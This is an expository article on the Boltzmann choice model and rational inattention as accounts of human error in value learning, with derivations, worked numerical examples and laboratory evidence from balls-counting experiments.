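# Rational inattention as a model of human error for value learning

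## Inferring values from choices, and the Boltzmann model of error

Value learning, also called reward learning, infers what a person wants from what they do. The evidence can be choices, demonstrations of a task, or judgments about which of two things is better. The result is a number for each outcome, called a reward or a utility. Economists estimate such utilities to forecast demand. In artificial intelligence, *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) instead motivates reward learning by the difficulty of writing by hand a reward function that always produces the behavior its designer intended.

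People make mistakes, so inferring their values from their choices requires an error model, which gives the probability of every choice, good or bad, for each set of values a person might hold. Suppose a diner orders fish on six visits out of ten and steak on the other four. The diner may like fish slightly more, or may much prefer fish but order in a hurry from a menu in a foreign language. Both explanations fit the record of orders, and we can distinguish them only by assuming something about how the diner makes mistakes. A program can imitate the diner without such an assumption, but to order better than the diner, it must determine whether the steak orders were mistakes.

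The usual model of error, the Boltzmann model, adds random noise to choices, and the noise matters less as the stakes rise. Rational inattention, a theory from economics, attributes mistakes to the time and effort it takes to find out which option is better. Under this theory, the diner could decipher the menu but may reasonably decide it isn't worth the effort.

### The formula and how to read it

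In the Boltzmann model the probability of choosing an option is proportional to the exponential of its value:

P(a) = exp(β·v(a)) / Σ exp(β·v(c))

Here v(a) is the value of option a, and the sum runs over every available option c. The rationality parameter β sets how strongly choices depend on value. At β = 0 the person picks uniformly at random, and as β goes to infinity the probability of picking the best option approaches 1. The model is named after the Boltzmann distribution in statistical mechanics, and economists call the same formula logit.

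With two options the formula depends only on the gap between them:

P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β·[v(a) − v(b)]))

When there are two options, the Boltzmann model is the Bradley–Terry model. In the older form of Bradley–Terry, each item has a positive strength p, and item i beats item j with probability p(i) / (p(i) + p(j)). Writing each strength as the exponential of a score gives the Boltzmann form. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presents the Bradley–Terry model as the basis of the standard reward model, which scores a language model's answers during training.

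In the Boltzmann model, the natural logarithm of the odds of choosing one option over another equals β times the gap between their values. If a person picks A over B in 75 cases out of 100, the odds are 3 to 1, and β times the gap is ln 3, or about 1.10. If the same person picks C over D in 90 cases out of 100, the odds are 9 to 1, and β times the gap is about 2.20, exactly twice as much. An even split implies no gap. Choice frequencies determine only the product of β and the gap, so the gap between A and B is 1.10 units of value if β = 1 and 0.55 if β = 2. This does little harm as long as β is the same for all the choices, because changing it then only changes the unit of measurement.

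Even a small change to the error model can alter the relative values inferred from the same choices. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained programs to play Atari games and control simulated robots by asking people to compare video clips one to two seconds long. They used Bradley–Terry, but added a 10 percent chance that the rater answers at random, on the grounds that human raters keep making some errors however large the difference. With this change, the 75 percent frequency above implies a gap of 1.25 (at β = 1) and the 90 percent frequency a gap of 2.83, so the second gap is about 2.3 times the first instead of twice.

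### Where the model came from

The formula has been derived in at least three ways, which differ in what the randomness represents. The psychologist R. Duncan Luce derived it in 1959 from the axiom that the odds of choosing one option over another don't depend on which other options are available. It follows that every option has a positive scale value, and that the probability of choosing an option is its scale value divided by the sum for all available options. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) explains that making the scale value an exponential function of reward gives the Boltzmann model.

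Daniel McFadden derived the same formula differently in economics in 1974. In his model, summarized in *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2000), each person's utility for an option is the sum of a part common to similar people and a part peculiar to that person, and everyone picks the option with the highest total. The analyst cannot see the personal part. If it is independent across options and follows a Gumbel (extreme-value) distribution, a bell-like curve, the shares of the population choosing each option follow the logit formula. β is then inversely proportional to the spread of the personal part.

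This derivation assumes that nobody makes a mistake, so if a quarter of commuters take the less popular train, a quarter of commuters have unusual tastes. McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, pointed out that this is formally equivalent to a single person whose utility function changes at random from one choice to the next. The equivalence is convenient for forecasting. McFadden recalled in ACCESS Magazine that before BART, the San Francisco Bay Area's new rail system, opened, his team predicted that it would carry 6.3 percent of work trips. The official forecast was about 15 percent, and the actual share in 1975 was 6.2 percent. He added that the team was right partly for the wrong reasons, because it had overestimated how far people would walk to a station and how many would take the bus. The equivalence is a problem for value learning, because a value learner should respect a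 person's unusual tastes but correct their slips.

The third origin is in machine learning. Inverse reinforcement learning recovers a reward function from demonstrated behavior, but any behavior is optimal under many reward functions, including one that is zero everywhere. Real demonstrations are also imperfect. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, addressed both problems by choosing the most spread-out probability distribution over routes that matches the observed averages of certain features, such as miles of highway or number of left turns. This distribution builds in no preference beyond what the features require, and it makes the probability of a route proportional to the exponential of its reward. They fitted the model to trips by 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers. On 53 percent of held-out trips, the predicted route matched at least 90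 percent of the driver's route by distance, compared with 43 percent for a model that always predicted the fastest route.

The Boltzmann model later spread in large part because it is convenient. Jeon and Dragan's group showed that a single choice rule can cover comparisons, demonstrations, physical corrections and even a person switching a robot off, which they treat as a choice between pressing the button and leaving the robot alone. They also derived the formula as the most spread-out distribution over choices whose average reward is within some margin of the best. A wider margin gives a lower β. Other researchers use rational inattention to derive Boltzmann choice from the cost of investigating the options.

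### What the formula implies about mistakes

When a person chooses between two options in the Boltzmann model, the chance of a mistake depends only on the size of the value gap compared with 1/β, and it falls as the gap grows. The person often picks the worse of two similar wines but almost never picks vinegar over wine, and the label on the bottle and the light in the room make no difference. The person picks the better option at least half the time for any β ≥ 0.

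Most people sometimes pick the worse of two options. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) uses the Linda problem as an example. In this psychological experiment, participants read about a woman who cared deeply about social justice as a student, then judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. Most pick the second, which cannot be more probable, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. No admissible β reproduces a majority for the wrong answer, so a program that fits the Boltzmann model to these responses will infer that the wrong answer is better, and more data will make it more confident. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, object to the model on the same ground, because framing effects, anchoring and loss aversion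 push people in particular directions, unlike random noise.

Researchers also don't usually let β vary with the circumstances. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) found that earlier work mostly left β out, which amounts to setting it to 1, or fixed it by rule of thumb for every kind of feedback. They also found that overestimating β damages the inferred reward. Horter and colleagues lower β for comparisons that a language model judges likely to be biased. This is sensible, but a β near zero only makes the program disregard an answer, even when the person wanted the opposite of what they chose.

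The most important assumption for what follows is that the person's choices respond to v(a), the worth of option a, as though the person knew it. When outcomes are uncertain, researchers substitute an expected value, but they commonly calculate it from their own model of the situation rather than from what the person noticed. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that Boltzmann rationality describes a failure to optimize a reward and is not a model of learning or exploration. The paper replaces the true reward with the person's estimate of it and assumes that the estimate approaches the true reward over time.

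Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, argues that a comparison can be hard either because the answers are close in value or because the difference between them is hidden. Suppose raters compare two answers from a chatbot, one of which contains a serious but well-hidden error. If few raters find the error, the votes will split nearly evenly, and a Bradley–Terry model fitted to the votes will assign the two answers nearly equal values. The quantity worth recovering is the value a person would assign after processing all the relevant information, which Xing calls the deliberative reward.

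### Duplicate options

The ratio of the Boltzmann probabilities of options a and b is exp(β·[v(a) − v(b)]), because the sum in their denominators cancels. Adding or removing other options therefore leaves the odds between a and b unchanged. This is Luce's axiom again, known as independence of irrelevant alternatives. It lets an analyst estimate the relative value of two options using only the people who chose one or the other.

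The Boltzmann model also gives bad answers when options resemble each other, an objection that the economist Gerard Debreu raised in 1960. In McFadden's illustration, people divide evenly between a bicycle and a pony. If the seller adds a second bicycle that differs only in color, those who wanted the pony should still want it, so half the choices should go to the pony and a quarter to each bicycle. The odds of choosing the pony over the first bicycle would then rise from 1:1 to 2:1. The Boltzmann model requires those odds to stay at 1:1, so it gives each option a third of the choices and predicts that some people will switch from the pony to a bicycle because a second color is available.

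Bobu and colleagues found the same fault in robotics, where the options are paths through space and nearly every path has others much like it. With one path to the left of an obstacle and one equally good path to the right, the Boltzmann model predicts that half of people go left. Adding two near-copies of the right-hand path lowers the prediction to a quarter. When the researchers gave people such a choice in a browser experiment, a model that discounts similar paths predicted the observed split better than the Boltzmann model did.

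The same fault distorts value learning, which infers values from choices. If people faced with the four paths still go left half the time and split the other half evenly among the three on the right, they take each right-hand path a sixth of the time. The odds of left against any one of them are 3 to 1, which under the Boltzmann model implies a value gap of ln 3 divided by β, as large as the gap between A and B in the earlier example. The program therefore infers a clear preference for going left that nobody holds.

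### States, signals and information

A few terms from probability and information theory help describe a person who does not yet know what the options are worth. Suppose someone is offered $10 for correctly naming which side of a coin under a cup faces up. The state is the fact the person is uncertain about, heads or tails. The prior is the person's belief before looking, which for a fair coin is one half each. A signal is an observation whose probability depends on the state, such as a quick glimpse under the cup that shows the correct side three times in four. The posterior is the person's belief after the signal. A glimpse of heads raises the probability of heads from 1/2 to 3/4.

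Entropy measures how uncertain a belief is. For a belief with probabilities p, it equals −Σ p·log₂ p, in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a belief of 3/4 against 1/4 has 0.81 bits, and a certain belief has 0 bits. Mutual information is the expected drop in entropy from observing the signal, so the glimpse carries 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 bits. A better glimpse, correct nine times in ten, carries 0.53 bits, and lifting the cup carries the full bit. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and one bit is about 0.69 nats. Xing computes the mutual information between the state and the person's action, as the average of log[π(a|ω) / π(a)], where π(a|ω) is the probability of action a in state ω and π(a) is its overall probability. The two calculations agree for someone who calls whatever the glimpse showed.

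More information earns more money here. On average, a blind guess earns $5, a guess after the poorer glimpse $7.50, a guess after the better one $9, and lifting the cup $10. The first 0.19 bits add $2.50, the next 0.34 bits add $1.50, and the last 0.47 bits add only $1. If looking takes effort, a person may have good reason to stop before they are certain and accept some wrong guesses.

The result changes if the coin lands heads nine times in ten and the person knows this. The probability that the coin is tails up and the poorer glimpse shows tails is 0.075, while the probability that it is heads up and the glimpse shows tails is 0.225. The posterior for tails after such a glimpse is therefore only 1/4. The sensible call is heads whatever the glimpse shows, so the person will be wrong every time the coin is tails up. This pull towards one option comes from prior beliefs and not from the case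 at hand, and is an example of a default tendency. A Boltzmann model fitted to the fair coin predicts that the person will still be right three times in four when the coin is tails up, because a correct call is still worth $10 more than a wrong one. An analyst who used this model and knew the coin's position but not the person's beliefs would have to conclude that the person likes saying "heads."

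The two accounts of error can thus make the same prediction about one coin and different predictions about the next, so which of them better predicts the mistakes people make in laboratories and markets is an empirical question. For value learning, it also matters whether replacing one account with the other changes the values inferred from the same choices, and by how much.

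## How rational inattention produces mistakes

In rational inattention, the person chooses what to look for and how closely to look, rather than getting a glimpse of fixed quality as in the coin examples. Mistakes follow from that choice. The economist Christopher Sims developed the idea to explain why prices and spending respond slowly to news. In *Implications of rational inattention*, Sims (2003) assumed that what people observe can affect their actions only through a channel of limited capacity, like a telegraph line that carries only so many bits per second. This limit makes people behave much as they would if their observations were noisy or if changing course were costly.

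Engh (2026) recounts in *A Comment on Rational Inattention with Arbitrary Choice Sets* that early work on the theory dealt with choices from a continuous range, such as how much to spend. Value learning mostly deals with choices from a list. Matějka and McKay (2015) analyzed that case in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* and found a formula closely related to the Boltzmann formula.

### The Shannon model

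Let v(a,ω) be the value of option a in state ω. The person doesn't know the state but has a prior p(ω). They choose a signal, observe it, and pick the option with the highest expected value under their posterior. They can choose any kind of signal, so they can study one option in detail and ignore another, or check only whether some option is terrible.

The signal costs λ times the mutual information between the signal and the state. Matějka and McKay motivate this cost with the example of a person who learns by asking yes-or-no questions and pays a fixed price for each one. The expected number of questions the person needs is proportional to the mutual information.

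It never pays to receive two different signals that lead to the same choice, because telling them apart costs something and changes nothing. Each option therefore needs at most one signal, which amounts to a recommendation to choose it. This lets us drop signals from the problem and treat the person as directly choosing π(a|ω), the probability of picking option a in state ω. They maximize

Σ p(ω)·π(a|ω)·v(a,ω) − λ·Σ p(ω)·π(a|ω)·ln[π(a|ω)/π(a)]

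where both sums run over all states and options, and π(a) = Σ p(ω)·π(a|ω) is the overall probability of choosing a. The first sum is the average payoff and the second is the mutual information in nats.

### Deriving the choice formula

Suppose the person considers picking option a slightly more often in state ω. For each unit of added probability, they gain v(a,ω) and pay an extra λ·ln[π(a|ω)/π(a)] for information. (Differentiating the second sum also gives a +1 from π(a|ω) and a −1 from π(a), which cancel.) Probabilities within a state must sum to 1, so picking one option more often means picking another less often. At the optimum no such swap helps, and the net gain is the same number m(ω) for every option the person ever picks:

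v(a,ω) − λ·ln[π(a|ω)/π(a)] = m(ω)

Solving for π(a|ω) gives π(a)·exp(v(a,ω)/λ)·exp(−m(ω)/λ). The last factor is common to all options, and the requirement that the probabilities sum to 1 determines it. The result is the Matějka–McKay formula:

π(a|ω) = π(a)·exp(v(a,ω)/λ) / Σ π(c)·exp(v(c,ω)/λ)

Here the sum runs over every option c. This is the Boltzmann formula with β = 1/λ, except that it multiplies each exponential by the overall probability of choosing that option. This has the same effect as adding λ·ln π(a) to the option's value. The added term is a default tendency that comes from what the person believed before looking. The person never learns the true values exactly, but chooses with the same probabilities as a Boltzmann chooser who knows them and is also biased towards the options that looked good beforehand.

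### Solving for the weights

The formula is not yet a prediction, because π(a) is itself an average of the probabilities on the left-hand side. Matějka and McKay substitute the formula back into the person's objective, where most terms cancel and only the weights remain:

maximize λ·Σ p(ω)·ln Z(ω), where Z(ω) = Σ π(c)·exp(v(c,ω)/λ)

The weights must be non-negative and sum to 1. To check a proposed set of weights, compute for each option

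K(a) = Σ p(ω)·exp(v(a,ω)/λ) / Z(ω)

At the optimum, K(a) equals 1 for every option the person sometimes chooses and is at most 1 for every option they never choose. Multiplying K(a) by π(a) gives the average of π(a|ω) over states, so when K(a) = 1, the weight π(a) equals the average probability of choosing a. Because the objective is concave, any weights that meet these conditions are optimal. The optimal weights are unique except in special cases, such as when two options are always worth the same and the person can divide their choices between them in any proportion.

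The weights usually have no closed form, and Engh calls this the hard part of the theory. A standard numerical method, the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, starts from a guess at the weights, computes the choice probabilities in every state, averages them to get new weights, and repeats until the weights converge.

Because the person chooses what information to get, rational inattention makes sharper predictions than a model of ignorance alone. Matějka and McKay prove that improving a person's beliefs about one option never lowers the probability of choosing it. This can fail when the signal is fixed rather than chosen. In their counterexample, two states are equally likely. Option 1 is worth −2 in the first state and 4 in the second, and option 2 is worth 0 in the first and −2 in the second. The person sees only a noisy reading of option 2's value, which reveals the state, so they pick option 2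 half the time. If option 2 improves to 0 in both states, the reading carries no information, and the person always picks option 1, which is worth 1 on average.

### When the result is the Boltzmann model

Suppose the options look alike beforehand, like a row of unmarked doors. Formally, relabeling the options leaves the prior unchanged. Take any optimal set of weights and permute them. The permuted weights must be just as good, since the person's problem looks the same under the new labels. The objective is concave, so the average of all the permuted sets is at least as good as each of them, and that average gives every one of the N options a weight of 1/N. Equal weights are therefore optimal, and they are the only optimum as long as the options sometimes differ in value. They cancel from the formula, leaving

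π(a|ω) = exp(v(a,ω)/λ) / Σ exp(v(c,ω)/λ)

This is the Boltzmann model with β = 1/λ, so the rationality parameter now measures how easily the person can find out what the options are worth. No other feature of the prior affects the formula, which stays the same whether the person expects the options to be nearly equal or very different.

### A safe option and a risky one

The condition fails whenever the person favors one option before looking. Suppose a safe option is worth 0.5, and a risky one is worth 1 with probability g and 0 otherwise. Matějka and McKay also use this pair. Let λ = 0.5.

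With two options only the gap between their values matters, and here the risky option is either 0.5 better or 0.5 worse. Setting K = 1 for both options gives the overall probability q of choosing the risky one:

q = [g·(e + 1) − 1] / (e − 1)

The number e ≈ 2.718 appears because the gap divided by λ is 1. If the formula gives a negative number, q is 0, and if it gives more than 1, q is 1.

At g = 0.5, the two options are equally attractive beforehand, q is 0.5, and the choice probabilities are Boltzmann with β = 2. The person picks the better option 73 percent of the time. Certainty would raise their average payoff from 0.50 to 0.75, but the information would cost 0.35, leaving them worse off than if they hadn't looked at all. Instead, they acquire 0.11 nats (0.16 bits) at a cost of about 0.06, which raises their average payoff to 0.62.

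At g = 0.4, q falls to 0.28. The person picks the risky option 52 percent of the time when it is better and 13 percent of the time when it is worse. The Boltzmann model with β = 2 still predicts 73 and 27 percent, because the values in each state haven't changed.

| Believed chance g that the risky option is worth 1 | Chance of picking it overall | Chance of picking it when it is worth 1 | Chance of picking it when it is worth 0 | Gap an analyst infers from Boltzmann with β = 2 when it is worth 1 (true gap 0.50) |
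|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 72% | 87% | 48% | 0.96 |
| 0.50 | 50% | 73% | 27% | 0.50 |
| 0.40 | 28% | 52% | 13% | 0.04 |
| 0.30 | 7% | 16% | 3% | −0.82 |
| 0.25 | 0% | 0% | 0% | no finite value |

The extra caution at g = 0.4 saves effort. If the person kept choosing as they did at g = 0.5, they would earn exactly the same average payoff, 0.57, but need about 17 percent more information.

An analyst who assumes the Boltzmann model infers from odds of 52 to 48 that the risky option is better by only 0.04. When the risky option is worth 0, the analyst infers a gap of −0.96 instead of the true −0.50. Both estimates differ from the true gap by λ·ln(0.28/0.72), or about −0.46. The analyst therefore correctly finds that the risky option is worth 1 more in its good state than in its bad one, but misjudges how it compares with the safe option. If g is below about 0.39, the person picks the risky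 option less than half the time even in its good state, so the analyst infers that it is worse than the safe option when it is better. Under the Boltzmann model, no β ≥ 0 would make the person pick the better option less than half the time.

The person's posteriors explain what happens further down the table. Whenever they look, they end up either 73 percent sure that the risky option is worth 1, and pick it, or 27 percent sure, and decline. These two beliefs are the same for every prior g between 0.27 and 0.73, and only how often each occurs changes. A person's posteriors must average out to their prior, and no average of these two can be below 0.27. When the prior is that low, the person stops looking and always takes the safe option.

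At g = 0.25 the risky option is better in a quarter of cases, and the person misses all of them. They choose the same way whether it is worth 1 or 0, so their choices carry no information about its realized value. An analyst who assumed the Boltzmann model would infer a lower and lower value as the data accumulated. More generally, Kristensen and Zhu (2026) observe in *Identification of Rational Inattention—Additive Random Utility Models* that choice probabilities carry very little information about values, beliefs and costs once some options are chosen with zero probability. They also stress that the prior is the person's own belief and need not match the true frequencies. A person who wrongly thinks g is 0.25 will ignore the risky option even if it is worth 1 most of the time.

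The value of g below which the person stops looking depends on λ and the stakes. In this example it is 1/(1 + exp(0.5/λ)), which is 0.38 if λ is 1 and 0.12 if λ is 0.25. Doubling every payoff has the same effect on choices as halving λ, so the person who ignores the risky option at g = 0.25 would investigate it if both options were worth twice as much. Separating the person's values from their beliefs and λ requires data in which the stakes vary in this way.

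### Duplicates and added options

Under rational inattention, the second bicycle no longer draws customers away from the pony if they know that the two bicycles are worth the same. Matějka and McKay prove that adding an option known to be worth the same as an existing one leaves the choice probabilities of all other options unchanged, and the two duplicates share the original's probability. If all three options instead look alike beforehand and turn out equally good, the person chooses each with probability one third, as the Boltzmann model predicts.

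Options that are merely related also affect one another. In another of Matějka and McKay's examples, a traveler chooses between a train that is always worth 0.5 and two buses, each equally likely to be fast (worth 1) or slow (worth 0). The less correlated the buses' speeds are, the more likely at least one bus is to be fast, and the traveler spends more effort comparing the buses with each other and less comparing them with the train. With λ = 0.4 and a correlation of −1/3 between the buses' speeds, the traveler never takes the train, even though both buses are slow one time in six.

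Adding an option can even make a person more likely to choose an existing one. With only the safe and risky options at g = 0.25, the person never picks the risky one. If we add a bet that pays 1 when the risky option is worth 0 and loses 1 when it is worth 1, the person starts to investigate the state, because the bet is attractive but dangerous. They then take the risky option when it looks good, which happens in 95 percent of the cases in which it is worth 1. Matějka and McKay proved that examples of this kind exist for every λ above zero. They are impossible in McFadden's random utility model, where each person knows their own tastes and picks their favorite, so a new option can only attract people away from the old ones.

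### The equivalence with random utility models

In *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention*, Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues (2017) proved that rational inattention models and random utility models are equivalent. This extended the link between rational inattention and the Boltzmann formula to random utility models in general. In these models, as in McFadden's, the utility of option a is v(a) + ε(a), where ε(a) is the part that the analyst can't see. Economists often replace the independent Gumbel distributions behind the Boltzmann formula with others, such as ones that let two similar options share part of their randomness.

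The argument starts from W(v), the expected utility of a person's favorite option, which is the average of the largest v(a) + ε(a). The probability of choosing an option equals the rate at which W rises with that option's v. Because W is convex, a standard duality result gives a second way to write it:

W(v) = maximum over choice probabilities q of [Σ q(a)·v(a) − W*(q)]

The same choice probabilities also solve a problem without random tastes, in which a person maximizes average value minus a penalty W*. For the Boltzmann model, the penalty is Σ q(a)·ln q(a), the negative of Shannon's entropy. Each other distribution of ε has its own penalty, and Fosgerau and colleagues call the negative of that penalty a generalized entropy. They replace Shannon's entropy with it in the cost of information, which becomes the generalized entropy of the overall choice probabilities minus the average, across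 states, of the generalized entropy of the choice probabilities in each state. A person facing this cost chooses exactly as the original random utility model predicts once the analyst adds to each option's value its own constant. With Shannon's entropy and λ = 1, that constant is ln π(a), the default tendency described earlier.

Shannon's entropy treats all options symmetrically. As a result, if the prior stays fixed, the odds between two options in the Shannon model can change from state to state only if the value of one of them changes. In an example from Fosgerau and colleagues, the value of a pineapple falls slightly, and most of the people who give it up switch to mango. Mango's share rises from 27 to 33 percent, while cheesecake's rises only from 46 to 47 percent. The Shannon model rules out this uneven shift, but some of the generalized costs allow it. However, according to *Modeling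 information acquisition* (2025), the Shannon model's predictions have a simpler structure than those of any other cost in the existing literature.

For value learning, the equivalence means that an analyst cannot tell from choice frequencies under a single prior whether people are making mistakes. The quarter of commuters on the less popular train may have unusual tastes, or some of them may not have learned that the other train suits them better. Both explanations can fit the data perfectly, even if the analyst knows how often people choose each train in every state.

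The equivalence holds only while people's prior beliefs stay fixed. According to the abstract of the published version, *Discrete choice and rational inattention* (2020), the result is limited to "one given prior over states", and the added constants summarize that prior. In the safe and risky example, the constant for the risky option relative to the safe one is 0 at g = 0.5 and −0.46 at g = 0.4. An analyst who estimates a random utility model at g = 0.5 and keeps the constants fixed will make wrong predictions at g = 0.4.

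The constants also change when the set of options changes. Fosgerau and colleagues give an example in which adding a fourth option raises the probability of choosing the third from 29 to 51 percent under Shannon's cost, and from 29 to 57 percent under one of their generalized costs. The fourth option has a high value exactly when the third does not, so adding it makes it worthwhile to investigate which of the two is better.

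The theorem also covers only costs built from generalized entropies, and many other costs exist. A December 2017 draft acknowledges that the step from signals to choices, which let us drop signals from the Shannon model, no longer holds for its asymmetric costs. It assumes from the start that the person selects choice probabilities directly. The result therefore shows that a suitable penalty on choice probabilities can reproduce any random utility model, but not that a person gathering evidence would behave that way.

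### Fixed capacity

In Sims's 2003 version, the person can process information for free up to a fixed capacity, instead of incurring a cost for each unit. This makes little difference within a single choice problem. Matějka and McKay note that the same formula holds, with λ replaced by the shadow cost of information, which is the extra payoff the person could get from one more unit of capacity.

The two models make different predictions across problems, because the shadow cost of a fixed capacity changes with the problem while λ stays constant. Suppose two people face the safe and risky options at g = 0.5. The first has an information cost of λ = 0.5 per nat, and the second has a fixed capacity of 0.11 nats, the amount the first chooses to acquire. Both pick the better option 73 percent of the time. If every payoff doubles, the first person acquires about three times as much information and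 is right 88 percent of the time. The second person is still right 73 percent of the time, and an analyst fitting the Boltzmann model would find that this person's β had halved.

The two people also differ on options that look bad beforehand. With the original payoffs and g = 0.25, the person who loses utility for each unit of information never picks the risky option. The person with fixed capacity can use all of it without penalty, so they look for the occasional strong sign that the risky option is good. They pick it about 12 percent of the time overall and about 41 percent of the time when it is better.

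### Thermodynamic accounts

A third theory, from physics, gives nearly the same formula. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, start from the fact that every decision-maker is a physical system, and changing a physical system's state takes work. For example, squeezing a gas molecule into a fraction p of its container at constant temperature takes work proportional to −ln p. They show that any cost of moving from one state of information to another must have this logarithmic form if it depends only on probabilities, adds up over successive steps, and is higher for less probable outcomes.

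A decision then consists of changing an initial pattern of behavior p₀ into a final one. The person maximizes average utility minus the cost of the change, which gives

p(a) = p₀(a)·exp(β·U(a)) / Σ p₀(c)·exp(β·U(c))

When β is 0, the person has no resources for deliberation and follows p₀. Ortega and Braun also allow negative values, and as β goes to minus infinity, the person always picks the worst option.

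With β = 1/λ, Ortega and Braun's formula has the same form as the Matějka–McKay formula, but p₀ is an input. It gives the 52 percent from the earlier example when p₀ = 0.28 for the risky option, and 73 percent when p₀ = 0.5. The theory doesn't tie p₀ to g, so it can fit the drop from 73 to 52 percent but can't predict it. It also can't explain why a person would stop choosing an option altogether, because any option with a positive p₀ has a positive probability of being chosen at every finite β.

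In Ortega and Braun's model, if a person must use the same p₀ in every state, their average cost is lowest when p₀ equals their overall choice probabilities. That cost is λ times the mutual information, the same as in the Shannon model. The Shannon model therefore describes someone whose habits already best suit the mix of situations they expect. Ortega and Braun's model also covers someone whose habits are out of date. If g falls from 0.5 to 0.4 and the person keeps p₀ at 0.5, they will still pick the risky option 73 percent of the time when it is better.

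Cundy and Filan (2018), in *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite the thermodynamic account to justify using the Boltzmann model in value learning. They argue that Boltzmann choice is optimal for someone who starts out indifferent between their actions and has limited energy for investigating them. This justification depends on the initial indifference. A diner who likes fish and steak equally, but whose habit favors fish by three to one, will order fish three times in four. A program that assumes initial indifference and β = 1 will infer that fish is worth 1.10 units more to the diner than steak.

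## Laboratory tests of whether people adjust their attention

If people choose how much to learn, they should look more closely when there is more to gain from looking. Neither the Boltzmann model nor McFadden's random utility model predicts this, because in both the noise in a person's choices stays the same whatever options they face. In signal detection theory, a standard model in the psychology of perception, people get a noisy reading of the state and make the best choice they can with it, but they cannot improve the reading. In Sims's fixed-capacity model, people decide what to look at, but not how much information they take in overall.

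An experimenter can tell these models apart by adding an option or by raising the reward for a correct answer.

| Model | Can adding an option make an existing one more popular? | Does a higher reward make people more accurate? |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann model with constant β | No | Yes |
| Signal detection theory | No | No |
| Fixed capacity | Yes | No |
| Rational inattention with a cost of information | Yes | Yes, or it leaves accuracy unchanged |

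### The balls task

In *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, Dean and Neligh (2018) showed students a screen with 100 balls, some red and some blue. The state was the number of red balls, for example 49 or 51. The students knew how likely each state was, and they chose between options whose payoffs depended on the state. There was no time limit, so anyone could count the balls and always be right, but very few did. Nobody could leave early by rushing, because everyone had to stay until the whole group finished. The mistakes therefore mostly reflect how much effort the students were willing to make, not the limits of their eyesight.

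Each student faced the same choice 50 to 75 times, with the balls in new positions each time. The result is state-dependent choice data, meaning how often a person chooses each option in each true state of the world. The experimenters knew what was on the screen and what each option paid, so they could tell which choices were mistakes.

In the two experiments described below, students earned points, and each point added one percentage point to their chance of winning a cash prize. Under expected utility theory, the value of the points is proportional to their number, so the experimenters didn't need to know how much each student disliked risk.

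### Adding an option

A model of choice satisfies monotonicity, also called regularity, if adding an option never raises the probability of choosing an existing one. The Boltzmann model satisfies it because a new option adds a positive term to the sum in the denominator and leaves the numerators unchanged, so the probability of every existing option falls. Signal detection theory also satisfies it, because after any given reading the person either does what they would have done before or switches to the new option.

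An inattentive chooser can break monotonicity, as in Matějka and McKay's example of the added bet. Dean and Neligh turned that example into an experiment. Option a always paid 50 points. Option b paid slightly more than 50 if there were 51 red balls and clearly less if there were 49. With only these two options, knowing the number of red balls was worth at most 2.5 points on average, so it made sense to take a without looking. They then added option c, which paid 100 points with 49 red balls and nothing with 51. Knowing the number was now worth at least 26 points on average. Half the time, people who looked would learn that there were 51 red balls, which made b the best choice.

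Twenty-eight students each faced both menus 75 times. When there were 51 red balls, adding c raised the share of choices going to b from 28.3 to 55.6 percent. When there were 49, the share rose only from 4.8 to 6.6 percent, which could easily be chance. The experiment had four versions with different payoffs for b, and the table gives the results for 51 red balls.

| Points b paid with 49 / 51 red balls | Share choosing b without c | Share choosing b with c | p-value |
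|---|---|---|---|
| 40 / 55 | 50.6% | 59.8% | 0.54 |
| 40 / 52 | 21.1% | 63.1% | 0.05 |
| 30 / 55 | 21.4% | 46.6% | 0.06 |
| 30 / 52 | 19.9% | 51.7% | 0.02 |
| All versions | 28.3% | 55.6% | below 0.01 |

Each version had seven students, so the individual rows are weak evidence. The combined result is much stronger, and pooling different people can't have produced it, because if each person obeys monotonicity, their average does too. When the students are considered individually, 39 percent violated monotonicity significantly.

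Caplin and Dean (2014), in *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition*, had already found the same kind of spillover with other participants. They also found that people concentrated on telling certain states apart when the payoffs made that more important. Dean worked on both studies, so a replication by an unconnected group would be stronger evidence.

Other theories can also explain why a new option makes an old one more popular. In *A Random Attention Model* (2017), people notice only some of the options and pick the best of those. Adding an option can change which ones they notice, whether or not noticing them is worth the effort. *Normative Ceilings and Stochastic Giving* (2023) cites an experiment by Filiz-Ozbay and colleagues in which 42 percent of subjects violated monotonicity. Its own model is about people sharing money, who have nothing to investigate.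 In that model, adding the option of giving everything away makes an equal split more popular. The paper also notes that many models allow violations without predicting where they will occur. Rational inattention does better in the balls task, because it gave a reason before the experiment to expect b to become more popular when there were 51 red balls.

### Consistency with some cost of attention

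The Shannon model assumes a particular cost of information, but experimenters can also test whether people's choices fit any cost of information. They need state-dependent choice data from several problems, as well as the payoffs and the person's prior. The choices fit some cost only if they satisfy two conditions.

The no-improving-action-switches condition, from Caplin and Martin's *A Testable Theory of Imperfect Perception* (2015), requires people to make the best use of whatever they have learned. To check it, the analyst calculates how often each state occurred among the occasions when a person chose option a. This gives the person's average posterior when choosing a. No other option should have a higher expected payoff under that posterior.

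Suppose there are two equally likely states, and the person earns the same reward for choosing a in state 1 or b in state 2. The condition then becomes

π(a|1) ≥ π(a|2)

so the person must choose a at least as often when it is right as when it is wrong. In Dean and Neligh's incentive experiment, students at the lowest reward chose a 74 percent of the time in state 1 and 40 percent of the time in state 2. When they chose a, the state was therefore 1 in 0.74/(0.74 + 0.40), or 65 percent, of cases. Someone who violated the condition would earn more by always doing the opposite of what they had intended.

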